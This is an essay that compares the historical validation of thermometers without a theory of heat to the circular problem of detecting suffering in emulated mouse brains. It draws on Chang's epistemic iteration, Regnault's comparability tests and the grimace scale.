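# Epistemic iteration and triangulation as ways out of circular validation in brain emulation welfare

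## The circle between checking an emulation and checking for distress

A whole brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce how a particular nervous system works, based on a scan of its structure. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out a roadmap for building one. Researchers record the activity of a living brain. After death, they chemically preserve the brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace which neurons connect to which. They then write a program that simulates neurons sending signals through the same connections, and adjust the many values the scan didn't determine until the program's activity resembles the recordings.

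Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in that person's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely make up an answer.

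Nobody has emulated a mouse. Its brain has about 70 million neurons, according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, and the largest piece anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with roughly 120,000. The company Eon Systems predicts a simulation of the mouse connectome, the brain's full wiring diagram, within two years. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* doubts that timeline, and the McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for the mapping alone.

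### Suffering before anyone can recognise it

If a model copies the causes of a mouse's behaviour closely enough, it may also copy whatever makes pain hurt. For such cases, Sandberg (2014) proposed a principle of analogy in *Ethics of brain emulations*. As BioEdge reports it, the principle is to assume that an emulation could have whatever mental properties the original has, and to treat it accordingly. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said he expected no agreement on whether emulations can suffer and no easy way to prove an answer. As a precaution, he advised giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

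A simulated opioid relieves an emulation's pain only if the emulation's opioid receptors work as a mouse's do, and researchers have to assess its distress to learn whether the dose has worked. The other precaution, leaving out the pain system, requires knowing which parts of the brain belong to that system, and the resulting emulation is no longer a faithful copy.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports a more serious version of the worry from the philosophers Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl. People who build conscious minds may cause suffering through engineering errors, and they may be unable to tell when a system has become conscious or what its consciousness is like. They would then go on causing suffering, possibly on an enormous scale, without knowing it. Chomanski's own subject is how vulnerable emulations are to whoever controls their hardware. He suggests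 that humanlike emulations might pay agencies to protect them, but an emulated animal cannot sign a contract, so he would consider letting outsiders sue on its behalf. A plaintiff would presumably have to show that the animal had suffered, and Chomanski notes that consciousness may be even harder to establish in animal emulations than in humanlike ones.

The process of developing a working emulation makes this worse. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds a human emulation, Emma, by averaging the scans of thousands of volunteers and then adjusting the result by trial and error. Emma goes through the equivalent of several million years of biological processing before her thinking resembles even dreaming or psychosis. Any realistic plan would also involve some adjustment, and each trial means running a model that is probably wrong.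 Damaged early versions could suffer in ways that no intact animal does, and developers would have the least reason to trust any assessment of them at that stage. Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists discarding imperfect emulations among the field's ethical problems. Eon Systems (2026) wrote that nobody knows what its simulated fly experiences, and a fly is a far simpler case.

### What developers would measure

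A fidelity check tests whether an emulation works like the nervous system it copies. For a mouse, researchers might record from a living animal's visual cortex while it watches an hour of film, fit the model to the first fifty minutes, and test how well it predicts the activity in the last ten. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this sort of comparison with held-out neural activity, as well as one in which the model drives a simulated or robotic body and researchers compare the body's movements with the animal's. The field has no standard criteria for passing either.

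In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) list in detail the tests that a full battery for a human emulation might contain. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes such emulations, and they define fidelity as how closely the emulation corresponds to the person scanned. Some tests measure how often neurons in the network fire, how much the gaps between spikes vary, and how strongly neurons fire in step. Others come from psychology, such as mazes, card sorting and memory for figures. The emulation should reproduce the original's weaknesses too, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic. Linssen and Koene want tests meant to measure the same thing to agree, and they call even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

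A distress indicator is a sign in behaviour or neural activity that observers take as evidence of suffering. One example is the mouse grimace scale, which Jeffrey Mogil's laboratory at McGill University introduced in 2010. Observers score pictures of a mouse's face on five features, including narrowed eyes and ear position. Scores rise during pain that lasts minutes or hours and fall when the mouse gets a painkiller. Observers could score an emulated mouse with a simulated face in the same way.

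### How the circle closes

Suppose that developers simulate an inflamed paw in an emulated mouse and want to know whether the emulation is in pain.

1. They score its face. The score is evidence of pain only if the grimace scale works in emulations.
2. Researchers validated the scale on living mice. It carries over only if the emulation's grimace comes from the same processes that produce a mouse's grimace, which is to say only if the emulation is faithful where pain is concerned.
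3. To find out whether it is faithful there, the developers have to compare its responses to painful events with a mouse's responses. Good predictions of activity in visual cortex would not settle the matter.
4. The grimace is one of those responses. How much a matching grimace counts towards faithfulness depends on whether it has the same source in the emulation as in the mouse, and the developers needed to know that already in step 1.

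Comparing movements alone does not break the circle. Researchers can compare the grimaces of an emulated mouse and a real one without any view about pain, count a match towards fidelity, and then rely on fidelity to justify the grimace scale. But matching outputs are not enough to establish fidelity, which is why researchers distinguish emulation from simulation. Developers can adjust values until the face looks right, whether or not there is anything like a mouse's pain behind it. Measurements of the simulated neurons help, but the developers then have to know which activity matters to pain, and that activity is itself a distress indicator.

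Asking an emulation whether it is in pain would not break the circle either. Sandberg told Live Science that people may need a human emulation they can ask, and he is right that the answer would be informative. But a model fitted to human behaviour will tend to answer as a human would, and how far to believe its answers depends on how faithful the model is.

A mismatch shows that the emulation is unfaithful, the scale doesn't work on it, or both, but not which. Suppose developers inflame the simulated paw and the face is scored as calm. The model may lack a working pain pathway, in which case nothing hurts and the scale is right. Or the pathway may work, but the scoring software can't read a rendered face because it was trained on photographs of real mice, and the emulation is suffering unnoticed. Developers who blame the model will strengthen its pain pathway and try again. If the scale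 was at fault, this will make a suffering animal suffer more. A match can also mislead, because a weak pain pathway and an oversensitive scoring program may cancel out.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat discrepancies as gaps in the model: missing structure, too few functional data, or poor modelling choices. That is sensible when the model is checked against a recording method that researchers have good reason to trust, but not when the measure it is checked against is itself under test. Linssen and Koene point out that a person's needs and goals could shift simply because the person has left a biological body, which would confound any comparison with the original. They suggest testing directly after the upload. The same thing could happen to a mouse. An emulated mouse that wakes in a crude virtual body, with no smells and no feeling in its whiskers, might be frightened *because* the copy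 of its brain is good. Distress that the original never showed would then be evidence of fidelity, even though a test that scored similarity to the original would count it against the emulation.

The sociologist Harry Collins named the general problem the experimenters' regress. He studied physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves after Joseph Weber announced in 1969 that his aluminium bars were picking them up. The physicists could judge a detector only by whether it gave the right result, but they needed a good detector to find out what the right result was. Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that experiment alone could not end such a dispute. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors with artificial pulses of known energy, and so had separate grounds for trusting those detectors. Developers of a mouse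 emulation can't calibrate the grimace scale this way, because nobody can put a known amount of suffering into a program and see whether the scale registers it.

### Vicious circles and mutual support

Mutual support is worth something when each part has some backing from outside the circle and the parts could have failed to fit. If two strangers vouch for each other's honesty and nobody else knows either of them, their testimony adds nothing, because two liars would say the same. The entries in a crossword, the philosopher Susan Haack's comparison, also support each other, but people can solve crosswords because each entry has its own clue and a wrong entry usually conflicts with another.

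In the mouse case, the grimace scale and the emulation both have some outside support. The grimace scale has a track record in living mice. The emulation has its wiring diagram and its successes or failures at predicting recordings unrelated to pain. But this support is weaker on the question at issue, which is whether a program is in pain.

Some philosophers, called foundationalists, hold that a chain of reasons must end in beliefs that don't depend on other beliefs for support. In measurement, the end of the chain would be an anchor, a case whose true state people accept before they apply the test being checked. No emulation as complex as an animal can serve as an anchor, because there is none that everyone agrees is in pain or free of pain.

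Coherentists deny that any beliefs have this special standing. They hold that a belief is justified when it belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. Linssen and Koene want a mutually consistent set of tests across network and behaviour, which is coherentist in spirit. The usual objection is that a well-plotted novel is also consistent but isn't true, and in the same way a set of tests can all agree and still be wrong about the world.

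### Two ways out, and what they share

Epistemic iteration, the philosopher Hasok Chang's term, means starting from an imperfect standard, using it to build a better one, and then using the new one to correct the old. Developers would trust the grimace scale provisionally and use it to find faults in the emulation's pain pathway. They would repair those faults, use the improved emulation to look for conditions in which facial expression doesn't match activity in the pathway, and revise the scale. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar self-correcting loop between modelling and experiment, though they apply it only to fidelity.

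Triangulation means testing a claim with several methods at the same time, instead of over many rounds, and using methods that would go wrong for different reasons. Developers might score the emulated mouse's face for signs of pain, look at activity in brain regions that respond to injury, and see whether the mouse learns to prefer water that contains a simulated painkiller. Bad rendering could distort the face score but would hardly affect the choice of water.

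The checks may rest on a shared assumption that would mislead them all if it were false. Some shared assumptions lie in the engineering, because the same program produces every indicator in an emulation. Linssen and Koene mention that simulating in time steps that are too large can make neurons fire together artificially. That could distort the face, the brain activity and the choice of water at once. Models also still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling, including by the body's own opioids, that changes how whole circuits respond. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the same recordings to supply both the values that developers fit and the benchmarks that the model must meet. Holding back part of a recording guards against a model that has merely memorised the rest, but not against a flaw in the recording method, which would affect both parts.

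Developers can vary such things as the time step, and the artificial synchrony gradually disappears as they shorten it. But they cannot vary the underlying, disputed assumption that running the right causal organisation on a computer is enough for experience. Koene observes that the validation metrics for emulations and any judgement about whether a procedure causes suffering both depend heavily on assumptions in the philosophy of mind. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* argues that simulations share only a mathematical structure with their targets, and Chomanski cites Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may need the specific hardware of neurons. If Mandelbaum's suggestion is true, an emulated mouse could pass every fidelity check, grimace at the right moments, choose the painkiller, improve with each round of correction, and still feel nothing, and more agreement among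 the checks would not expose the error.

So iteration and triangulation can at most raise confidence on the supposition that programs of this kind can feel at all. That is still useful, because developers who take the supposition seriously need to know when their emulated mouse is in pain, and they could most easily get this wrong through their engineering assumptions.

Nobody appears to have published an analysis of this exact circle for emulations. The publisher's release on Sandberg's paper, *Can software suffer?* (2014), lists the accuracy of emulations and their capacity to suffer as separate questions. Linssen and Koene discuss fidelity at length but leave moral status unsettled, and Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately exclude ethics and consciousness. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint, argues that emulation makes digital suffering a matter of empirical measurement rather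 than philosophy, which is true only if somebody can first validate the measure. The argument therefore has to come from fields that faced the same circle earlier, such as thermometry, where researchers had to judge their instruments before anyone had an accepted temperature to test them against.

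## Thermometers before a theory of heat

An eighteenth-century instrument maker could fill one glass tube with mercury, another with alcohol and another with water. He could mark where each liquid stood at the freezing and boiling points of water, call the marks 0 and 100, and divide the distance between them into a hundred equal steps. The three thermometers then agreed at 0 and at 100, because he had forced them to. In between they did not agree:

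| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Three thermometers filled with different liquids read 50, 44 and 26 in the same bath. At most one of these liquids expands evenly as it warms, and possibly none does. The readings come from Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, reproduces them.

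Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Researchers want to know a quantity X (temperature) that they can't observe directly, so they infer it from a quantity Y (the height of a liquid in a tube) that they can. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), which gives the temperature for each height. To find f by experiment, they would have to plot heights against temperatures, but they can't get the temperatures without already knowing f.

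A good theory of how liquids expand would give f without any plotting. But physicists could test such a theory only with a thermometer they already trusted, as Chang points out in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*. He says he was completely stuck on these two circles when he began the book.

The mouse emulation poses the same problem. X is how much the animal suffers, Y is its grimace score, and f is the rule that converts a score into an amount of suffering. Nobody can plot suffering against grimace score.

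The physicist Ernst Mach held that no fact settles which liquid expands most evenly, because "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning until people choose a standard liquid. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that this leaves out the experiments that guided the actual choice. Mach's answer would have a more serious problem if applied to suffering, because agreeing on a scale that doesn't register an animal's pain wouldn't make the pain go away.

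### Sensation and the thermoscope

The first standard of temperature was how things felt to the skin, which is unreliable. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a while, then puts both in the same lukewarm water, it feels cold to the hand that was in hot water and warm to the other.

A thermoscope is a tube of liquid with no numbers on it. It can show that one bath is warmer than another, or that two are equally warm, but not by how much they differ. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, but the thermoscope gives one reading, and people came to trust it over their hands. But they first trusted it only because the liquid rose when they felt warmer and fell when they felt colder.

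Chang calls this relation the principle of respect. The new standard has to agree with the old one well enough to count as a standard of the same thing, but it may overrule the old one in particular cases. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but which thermoscopes show to be warmer. Chang gives no figure for how much agreement is enough. He asks only that people respect the old standard as far as they plausibly can.

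### Fixed points and boiling water

Putting numbers on a thermoscope requires fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 Edmond Halley complained that every workman kept his own standards. The NYU notes list fixed points that people had proposed: the greatest summer heat, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water that a hand held still could bear. Isaac Newton used melting snow and the heat of blood.

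A thermoscope, which ranks temperatures without assigning them numbers, is enough to check whether a point is fixed. If it stood higher in summer blood than in winter blood, for example, that would show that blood heat varies. People could therefore use thermoscopes to choose the fixed points that made numbered thermometers possible.

Boiling water was a troublesome fixed point for thermometers. When the Royal Society appointed a committee to address the problem in 1776, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. Air pressure caused some of this variation, so the committee set a standard pressure of 29.8 inches of mercury. But how the water boiled also mattered. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher on the committee, suspected that dissolved air made water bubble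 too early, and he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove it. The purified water reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively.

Purifying the water had therefore made its boiling point less reliable as a fixed point. The vessel also affected the boiling temperature. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232°C in glass and at 100.000°C in metal, and that dropping iron filings into the glass vessel lowered the boiling temperature to 100.000°C. By 1869 Georg Krebs had heated liquid water to 200°C.

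Henry Cavendish, who led the committee, recommended holding the thermometer in the steam rather than in the water. This worked very well. François Marcet later found that even when water boiled at over 105°C, its steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C. No one had a satisfactory explanation for this. Around 1880, John Aitken showed that the steam point isn't strictly fixed either, because without dust, steam can cool below its normal condensing temperature and remain steam. The steam point had seemed fixed because ordinary air contains dust and nobody had filtered it out.

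Physicists can now explain this. *The Problem of Coordination*, a preprint by Rudnyi (2025), explains it by nucleation sites, the places where bubbles can start to form. Water and steam are in equilibrium at a definite temperature, but how promptly water boils at that temperature depends on these sites. Thermometer makers had used the standard for about a century without knowing this.

So an anchor can be dependable for reasons its users don't know, which is encouraging, but it can stop being dependable when someone removes an impurity it relied on. A living mouse has hormones, an immune system, a gut and whiskers, and its grimace may track its pain only because some of these are always there. A simulated mouse in a simplified virtual body may lack them, so its grimace could be an unreliable sign of pain, just as boiling was an unreliable sign of temperature in De Luc's purified water.

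### De Luc's mixtures

Once the two fixed points were settled, it was still unclear which liquid gave the most accurate readings between them. De Luc set out to make baths whose temperatures he could calculate. If he mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing point and water at the boiling point in an insulated vessel, the mixture should end up exactly halfway between the two, and other proportions would give other temperatures. He could then put each thermometer into the mixture and see which reading came closest to the calculated temperature.

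De Luc used a scale on which water boils at 80, so the halfway mixture should read 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, camomile oil 37.2, thyme oil 37.0, saturated salt water 34.9, alcohol 33.7 and plain water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and a delighted De Luc wrote that nature had surely given people mercury for making thermometers. But even mercury didn't match the calculated temperatures exactly. When the calculated temperature rose by five degrees, the mercury rose by 4.6 near freezing and by 5.3 near boiling.

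The calculation assumed that no heat was lost and that the specific heat of water is constant, meaning that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. If warming water from 70 to 80 degrees takes more heat than warming it from 0 to 10, a mixture of equal amounts of hot and cold water won't settle at the midpoint of their starting temperatures. To test whether the specific heat is constant, an experimenter would add equal doses of heat and see whether the temperature rose by equal steps, which would require a thermometer he already trusted.

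Other theorists rejected the assumption but disagreed about the direction of the error. Most thought that heat was a material fluid, called caloric. John Dalton followed a version in which a body's temperature depends on how much caloric it holds relative to its capacity, as the water level in a bucket depends on how wide the bucket is. Hot and cold water shrink slightly when they mix, and Dalton inferred that their capacity for caloric shrinks too. This would raise the temperature, so he concluded that mixtures are *hotter* than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy preferred Antoine Lavoisier's version, in which some caloric combines chemically with matter and no longer affects its temperature. He thought that more caloric combines at low temperatures, and he concluded that mixtures are *colder* than De Luc had calculated. Dalton wrote in 1808 that mixing water was of little use for finding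 the true mean temperature until somebody settled the question of specific heat.

In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace tried to determine by theory alone which thermometer was correct. Let ρ be the density of a gas and c the free caloric in each of its molecules. From assumptions about how caloric repels caloric, Laplace argued that the pressure P is proportional to ρ²c². From assumptions about how molecules emit and absorb caloric, he argued that the temperature T is proportional to ρc². Together these make P proportional to ρT. Since density is inversely proportional to volume, the volume of a gas at constant pressure is then proportional to its temperature, and an air thermometer is correct.

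Textbooks now give this law for an ideal gas, but Laplace derived it from the behaviour of caloric, a fluid that doesn't exist. His readers in 1821 could not tell that his conclusion was correct and his premises false, and anyone who rejected the premises had no reason to accept the thermometer.

### Regnault's comparability test

Henri Victor Regnault, working for a French government commission that wanted reliable figures for steam engines, published his results in 1847. He tested thermometers for what he called comparability, without trying to establish the true temperature of anything. A thermometer that gives true temperatures must at least give the same reading whenever the circumstances are the same, and thermometers of one type must agree with each other. So he took one type at a time, varied how it was made, and compared the variants at the same temperatures.

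He varied the glass in the mercury thermometers. The first column of the table gives the reading of an air thermometer. The others show how many degrees higher or lower mercury thermometers made with four kinds of glass read in the same bath.

| Air thermometer (°C) | Choisy-le-Roi crystal | Ordinary glass | Green glass | Swedish glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | +0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
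| 200 | +1.25 | −0.30 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| 250 | +3.00 | +0.05 | +1.85 | +1.44 |
| 300 | +5.72 | +1.08 | – | – |
| 350 | +10.50 | +4.00 | – | – |

At the top of the range, two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees, because the glass expands as well as the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand by different amounts. Regnault could tell that at least one of them had to be wrong without knowing the true temperature.

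In his air thermometers, Regnault varied the density of the air. Air held at a constant volume rises in pressure as it warms, and he read the temperature from the pressure. One thermometer held air at a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury at the freezing point, and another held thinner air at 583 millimetres. In one bath both read 95.57°C. They differed by 0.02 degrees near 212°C and by 0.29 degrees, the largest difference, near 340°C. Regnault declared that from then on he would use only the air thermometer above 100°C.

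He also compared an air thermometer with one filled with another gas, sulfuric acid. The two agreed at 97.56°C but differed by 1.21 degrees near 195°C and by 2.95 degrees near 320°C. Gay-Lussac and Dalton had each reported in 1802 that all gases expand by the same fraction, which had seemed a good reason to think that gases reveal temperature in an especially pure way. Regnault's comparison weakened this theoretical reason for trusting air, even though air passed his test.

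The test relies on one general premise, that a real physical property can't have two different values in the same situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. It doesn't depend on a theory of heat, so someone who believes in caloric and someone who thinks heat is motion can both accept it. Chang doesn't think logic or experiment can prove the principle, and he allows that such principles might be false, but it is hard to see what measuring something would mean without it.

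De Luc and Regnault both relied on what Chang calls overdetermination, which means determining the same quantity more than once and checking whether the results agree. De Luc compared a reading with a calculation, so a disagreement could be due to the thermometer, the assumed specific heat of water or a leaky vessel. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that experiments in general have this problem, because a failed prediction counts against a whole group of hypotheses without singling one out. Regnault's version, which Chang calls minimalist, compared readings with other readings and so left far fewer hypotheses to blame.

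Regnault seems to have cheated a little. The thin tubes of his air thermometer held some air outside the bath, and he had to correct for its temperature. He measured it with a mercury thermometer, the type he had just discredited. According to the NYU notes, Chang allows this for three reasons. There was little air in the tubes, so an error there would hardly change the result. Mercury thermometers went wrong only at high temperatures, and the tubes weren't hot. And the test was whether the air thermometers' final readings agreed, which they would not have done if the mercury thermometer had spoiled them. An instrument that is bad in one range may still be good enough in another, provided that its errors would show up in the result.

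Even a clean test can fail to give an answer. Several types of thermometer might have passed Regnault's test, each consistent with itself but not with the others, or none might have passed. Air thermometers passed and mercury thermometers failed, but that result depended on facts about the world, and his method could not guarantee it.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang describes this history as epistemic iteration, a process that creates knowledge in successive stages, each building on the one before, to better serve certain aims of inquiry. A new stage can improve on the last through enrichment or self-correction. In enrichment, the earlier system stays in place and becomes more precise or reaches further. Adding a numerical scale to the thermoscope did this, as did the pyrometers that potters and chemists later used for temperatures beyond the range of mercury. In self-correction, the new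 stage overturns part of the old one. Chang compares this to using his glasses to see the scratches on them. People first trusted thermoscopes because they generally agreed with sensation, then used them to correct sensation. Regnault later found the faults in mercury thermometers partly by using mercury thermometers.

When Daniel Fahrenheit mixed liquids of different temperatures, the vessel's own temperature altered the result. To avoid this, the experimenter should first bring the vessel to the temperature the mixture will have, but that is the temperature he is trying to find. Chang's solution, described in the NYU notes, shows in detail how correction can work. The experimenter starts with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measures the mixture, brings the vessel to the measured temperature and repeats the experiment.

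Made-up numbers show why this works. Suppose the liquids on their own would settle at 60 degrees, and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the outcome. With the vessel at 50, the experimenter's starting guess, the mixture comes to 59 (nine-tenths of 60 plus a tenth of 50). With the vessel at 59 it comes to 59.9, and with the vessel at 59.9 it comes to 59.99. Three rounds reduce the error from ten degrees to a hundredth of a degree because the liquids contribute nine-tenths of the result each time. If the vessel accounted for all of it, every round would return 50, a perfectly stable answer that reflected only the experimenter's guess.

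Emulations also face this danger. If developers adjust the pain pathway until the emulation's facial expressions match a mouse's, and then use those expressions to assess the pathway, they are mostly measuring their own adjustments. Iteration will help only to the extent that each round adds information from outside the emulation, such as a new recording from a living animal.

Chang took the idea from mathematics, where iteration is more orderly. To find the square root of 2 by Newton's method, one can start with a guess of 1 and apply the same formula repeatedly to get 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Science has no fixed formula for getting from one stage to the next, and Chang told The HPS Podcast that he had left this part vague and that somebody ought to work it out. Anyone can also check the mathematical answer by squaring 1.4142 and seeing that the result is close to 2, but nobody in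 1847 had a comparable way to check a thermometer reading.

Perhaps for this reason, Chang claims only that iteration leads to progress, not that it leads to truth. By progress he means an increase in any quality that people generally value in knowledge, such as accuracy, consistency, scope or simplicity. He argues that truth can't be the criterion for progress, even if it is the final aim of science, because nobody can compare a theory with the truth directly. He thinks that coherentism, the view that beliefs justify one another, explains how knowledge improves better than it explains why knowledge is justified at any given moment.

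Chang also accepts that iteration can fail. Some lines of inquiry are dead ends, as alchemy was, and the only remedy is to start again somewhere else. Others settle into a stable state that isn't the best one available. When psychiatrists asked Chang whether this might have happened to their diagnostic categories, he replied that stability is still worth something. That may be true for a classification of illnesses that doctors keep revising, but a stable distress indicator that is wrong would let developers run suffering animal emulations for years while believing they were doing no harm.

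### The realist reply

Isaac thinks that Chang concedes too much. He accepts the history, including its circularity, but argues that people still learn something true about the world from successful measurement. His case depends on the convergence and precision of such measurement.

Measurements converge when methods based on different theories give the same value. Early in the twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several unrelated ways. Jean Perrin calculated it from Brownian motion, the jiggling of small grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan calculated it from the charge on oil drops, an experiment in which Brownian motion was only noise. Others used the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. If the number were a product of one theory's assumptions, methods that didn't share those assumptions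 would be unlikely to give the same value.

Isaac uses "precision" to mean that repeated measurements fall close together, and he argues that it constrains researchers more than coherence does. Someone classifying animals can always redraw a boundary to fit an awkward case, but someone assigning numbers can't, because the distance between 100.0 and 101.2 is fixed before any measurement is made. Investigators who got different readings for boiling water in glass and metal vessels had to find vessels in which the difference shrank, and it would shrink only if something in nature was stable. Measurements of Avogadro's constant also became more precise, going from two or three significant figures in the early work to four by 1911 and at least nine by 2014.

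Isaac defends what he calls fixed point realism, the view that successful measurements correctly represent stable points in the world, such as the boiling point of water or the freezing point of oxygen, and the distances between them. This view doesn't require the current theory of what those points are to be correct. The boiling point of water has remained a stable point even though theories of heat have changed completely since De Luc.

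This seems right about temperature, and it explains better than Chang does why the numbers kept improving. But it helps less with suffering. Isaac restricts the argument to scales with meaningful distances, which excludes scales that only sort or rank. The grimace scale still only ranks, like a thermoscope. A score of 4 probably indicates more pain than a score of 2, but nobody has shown that it indicates twice as much, or that the step from 2 to 4 equals the step from 4 to 6. Isaac also notes that all the methods for measuring Avogadro's constant assumed that matter consists of particles. Their agreement supports the number, but he doesn't count it as the same kind of support for the particles. Distress indicators for an emulation likewise share the assumption that a program can be distressed.

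Comparability is weaker still than convergence. Let a thermometer's reading be g(T, p), where T is the true temperature and p is some detail of its construction, such as the density of the air. Regnault held T constant and changed p. When the reading stayed the same, he learned that g doesn't depend on p, but not how g depends on T. If air expanded faster and faster as it warmed, every air thermometer would have been wrong by the same amount and still passed his test. According to the NYU notes, Regnault did not establish that air expands evenly with temperature, and his tests reached only about 340°C. Physicists got stronger grounds for trusting air thermometers only later, when James Joule and William Thomson found, as *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* recounts, that Regnault's instruments agreed in practice with Thomson's absolute scale.

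The test also has no built-in stopping point. Regnault could always have varied something else, and Granados Mateo observes that at some point Regnault had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

### What an emulation project would need

To follow this example, developers would first need a rough standard they had some reason to trust. They have one in the grimace scale, which works tolerably well in living mice. Sensation was a better starting point, though, because the people who built thermoscopes could put a hand and a tube into the same bath, and everyone agreed that ice was cold and fire was hot. Developers can't feel what an emulation feels. At best they can expose a living mouse and an emulated one to the same event, which again relies on the emulation's fidelity.

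Philosophers disagree about whether standards for mental states can improve as thermometers did. Tal doubts that iteration could settle what well-being questionnaires measure, because what well-being is depends partly on ethical considerations, which vary with context. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, a 2018 conference abstract, adds that people cannot standardise the meaning of quality of life as they can that of temperature. Sherry (2011) is more hopeful and argues that the way temperature became a quantity is a better model for mental attributes than formal measurement theory. Pain from an inflamed paw is narrower than quality of life, so Tal's doubt applies less to it. The doubt would apply fully to questions such as whether an emulated mouse has a life worth living.

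Developers would also need to be able to repeat their measurements easily. In one sense, repetition has never been easier. De Luc shook a flask for four weeks to prepare one experiment, while developers can save the state of an emulation and restart it a thousand times. But a program restarted from the same state with the same random numbers produces the same output, and that agreement isn't evidence because the result could not have been different. The runs therefore have to differ in their noise, their starting states or the animal scanned. If the emulation can feel, a thousand runs with an inflamed paw would also cause pain a thousand times, whereas Regnault could repeat measurements in his baths without hurting anything.

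Finally, they would need parameters to vary, and software has plenty. The difficulty is changing the instrument without changing what it measures. Regnault could change the glass in a thermometer and be sure that the bath stayed at the same temperature. Developers can do the same if they record one run of the emulation and change only the steps that lead from the recorded brain activity to the score: how the program draws the face, the angle of the virtual camera, and the software that does the scoring. The mouse's state is then the same in every version, so if the scores differ, the indicator is at fault. Replaying the recording doesn't run the brain again, so this test would add little or no suffering.

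Changing the time step or the neuron model is different, because these are parts of the simulated brain. If the face then scores 2 in one version and 6 in another, the indicator may be unreliable, or the second mouse may be in more pain. The principle of single value allows this, since two brains can have different values. To apply Regnault's test here, developers would first need a separate reason to think that the change doesn't affect the animal's pain.

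## Temperatures beyond the range of the first thermometers

Regnault's comparisons stopped at about 340°C. Mercury boils slightly above that, and a potter's kiln is hundreds of degrees hotter. Mercury also freezes in a hard Siberian winter. People still wanted to know how hot their kilns were and how cold Siberia was, so they kept talking about temperatures their best instrument could not measure, and soon began giving figures for them.

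Developers who used the grimace scale to score an emulated mouse's face would be in a similar position. The scale has been validated only in living mice, so applying it to a program is a case of transfer, which means using an indicator validated in one kind of system to judge another.

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the operations people use to measure it. If he was right, kiln temperature and room temperature are different concepts, because people measure them in different ways. Chang disagrees. According to the NYU notes, he points out that before anyone could measure the heat of a kiln, people took it to be more of the same thing as the heat of boiling water. He asks that a new standard conform to whatever the concept already means in the new range and agree with the old standard wherever both work. Even the first requirement is contentious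 for an emulation, because many people doubt that a program can be in pain, whereas nobody doubted that kilns were hot.

### Frozen mercury

Johann Gmelin, who explored Siberia between 1733 and 1743, reported that birds fell out of the air as if dead and that his thermometer went down to −120°F. He trusted that reading because he thought a thermometer couldn't be wrong in the way the senses can. It was very cold, but the reading was too low because his mercury had frozen. Mercury shrinks abruptly when it freezes, by about as much as it would if it cooled by 200 Celsius degrees without freezing, so the column can drop a long way while the temperature stays the same. A frozen thermometer still gives a reading, and Gmelin had no reason to suspect his was wrong. Scoring software would likewise keep producing scores for an emulated face whether or not the scores meant anything.

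In St Petersburg in the winter of 1759–60, Joseph Adam Braun froze mercury in a mixture of nitric acid and snow. Measuring its freezing point with a mercury thermometer was difficult, because the mercury in the tube starts to solidify at that temperature. Thomas Hutchins found a partial solution at Fort Albany, on Hudson Bay, in 1781–82. He put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled both. The outer mercury froze first, while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid, and he read off −40°F (−40°C).

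Hutchins's result had two weaknesses. Liquids can cool below their freezing point without freezing, so mercury that is still liquid may be colder than that point. He also had to assume that mercury contracts evenly all the way down. De Luc had claimed in 1772 that mercury does and alcohol does not, but he couldn't prove it because he had no trusted thermometer for such low temperatures.

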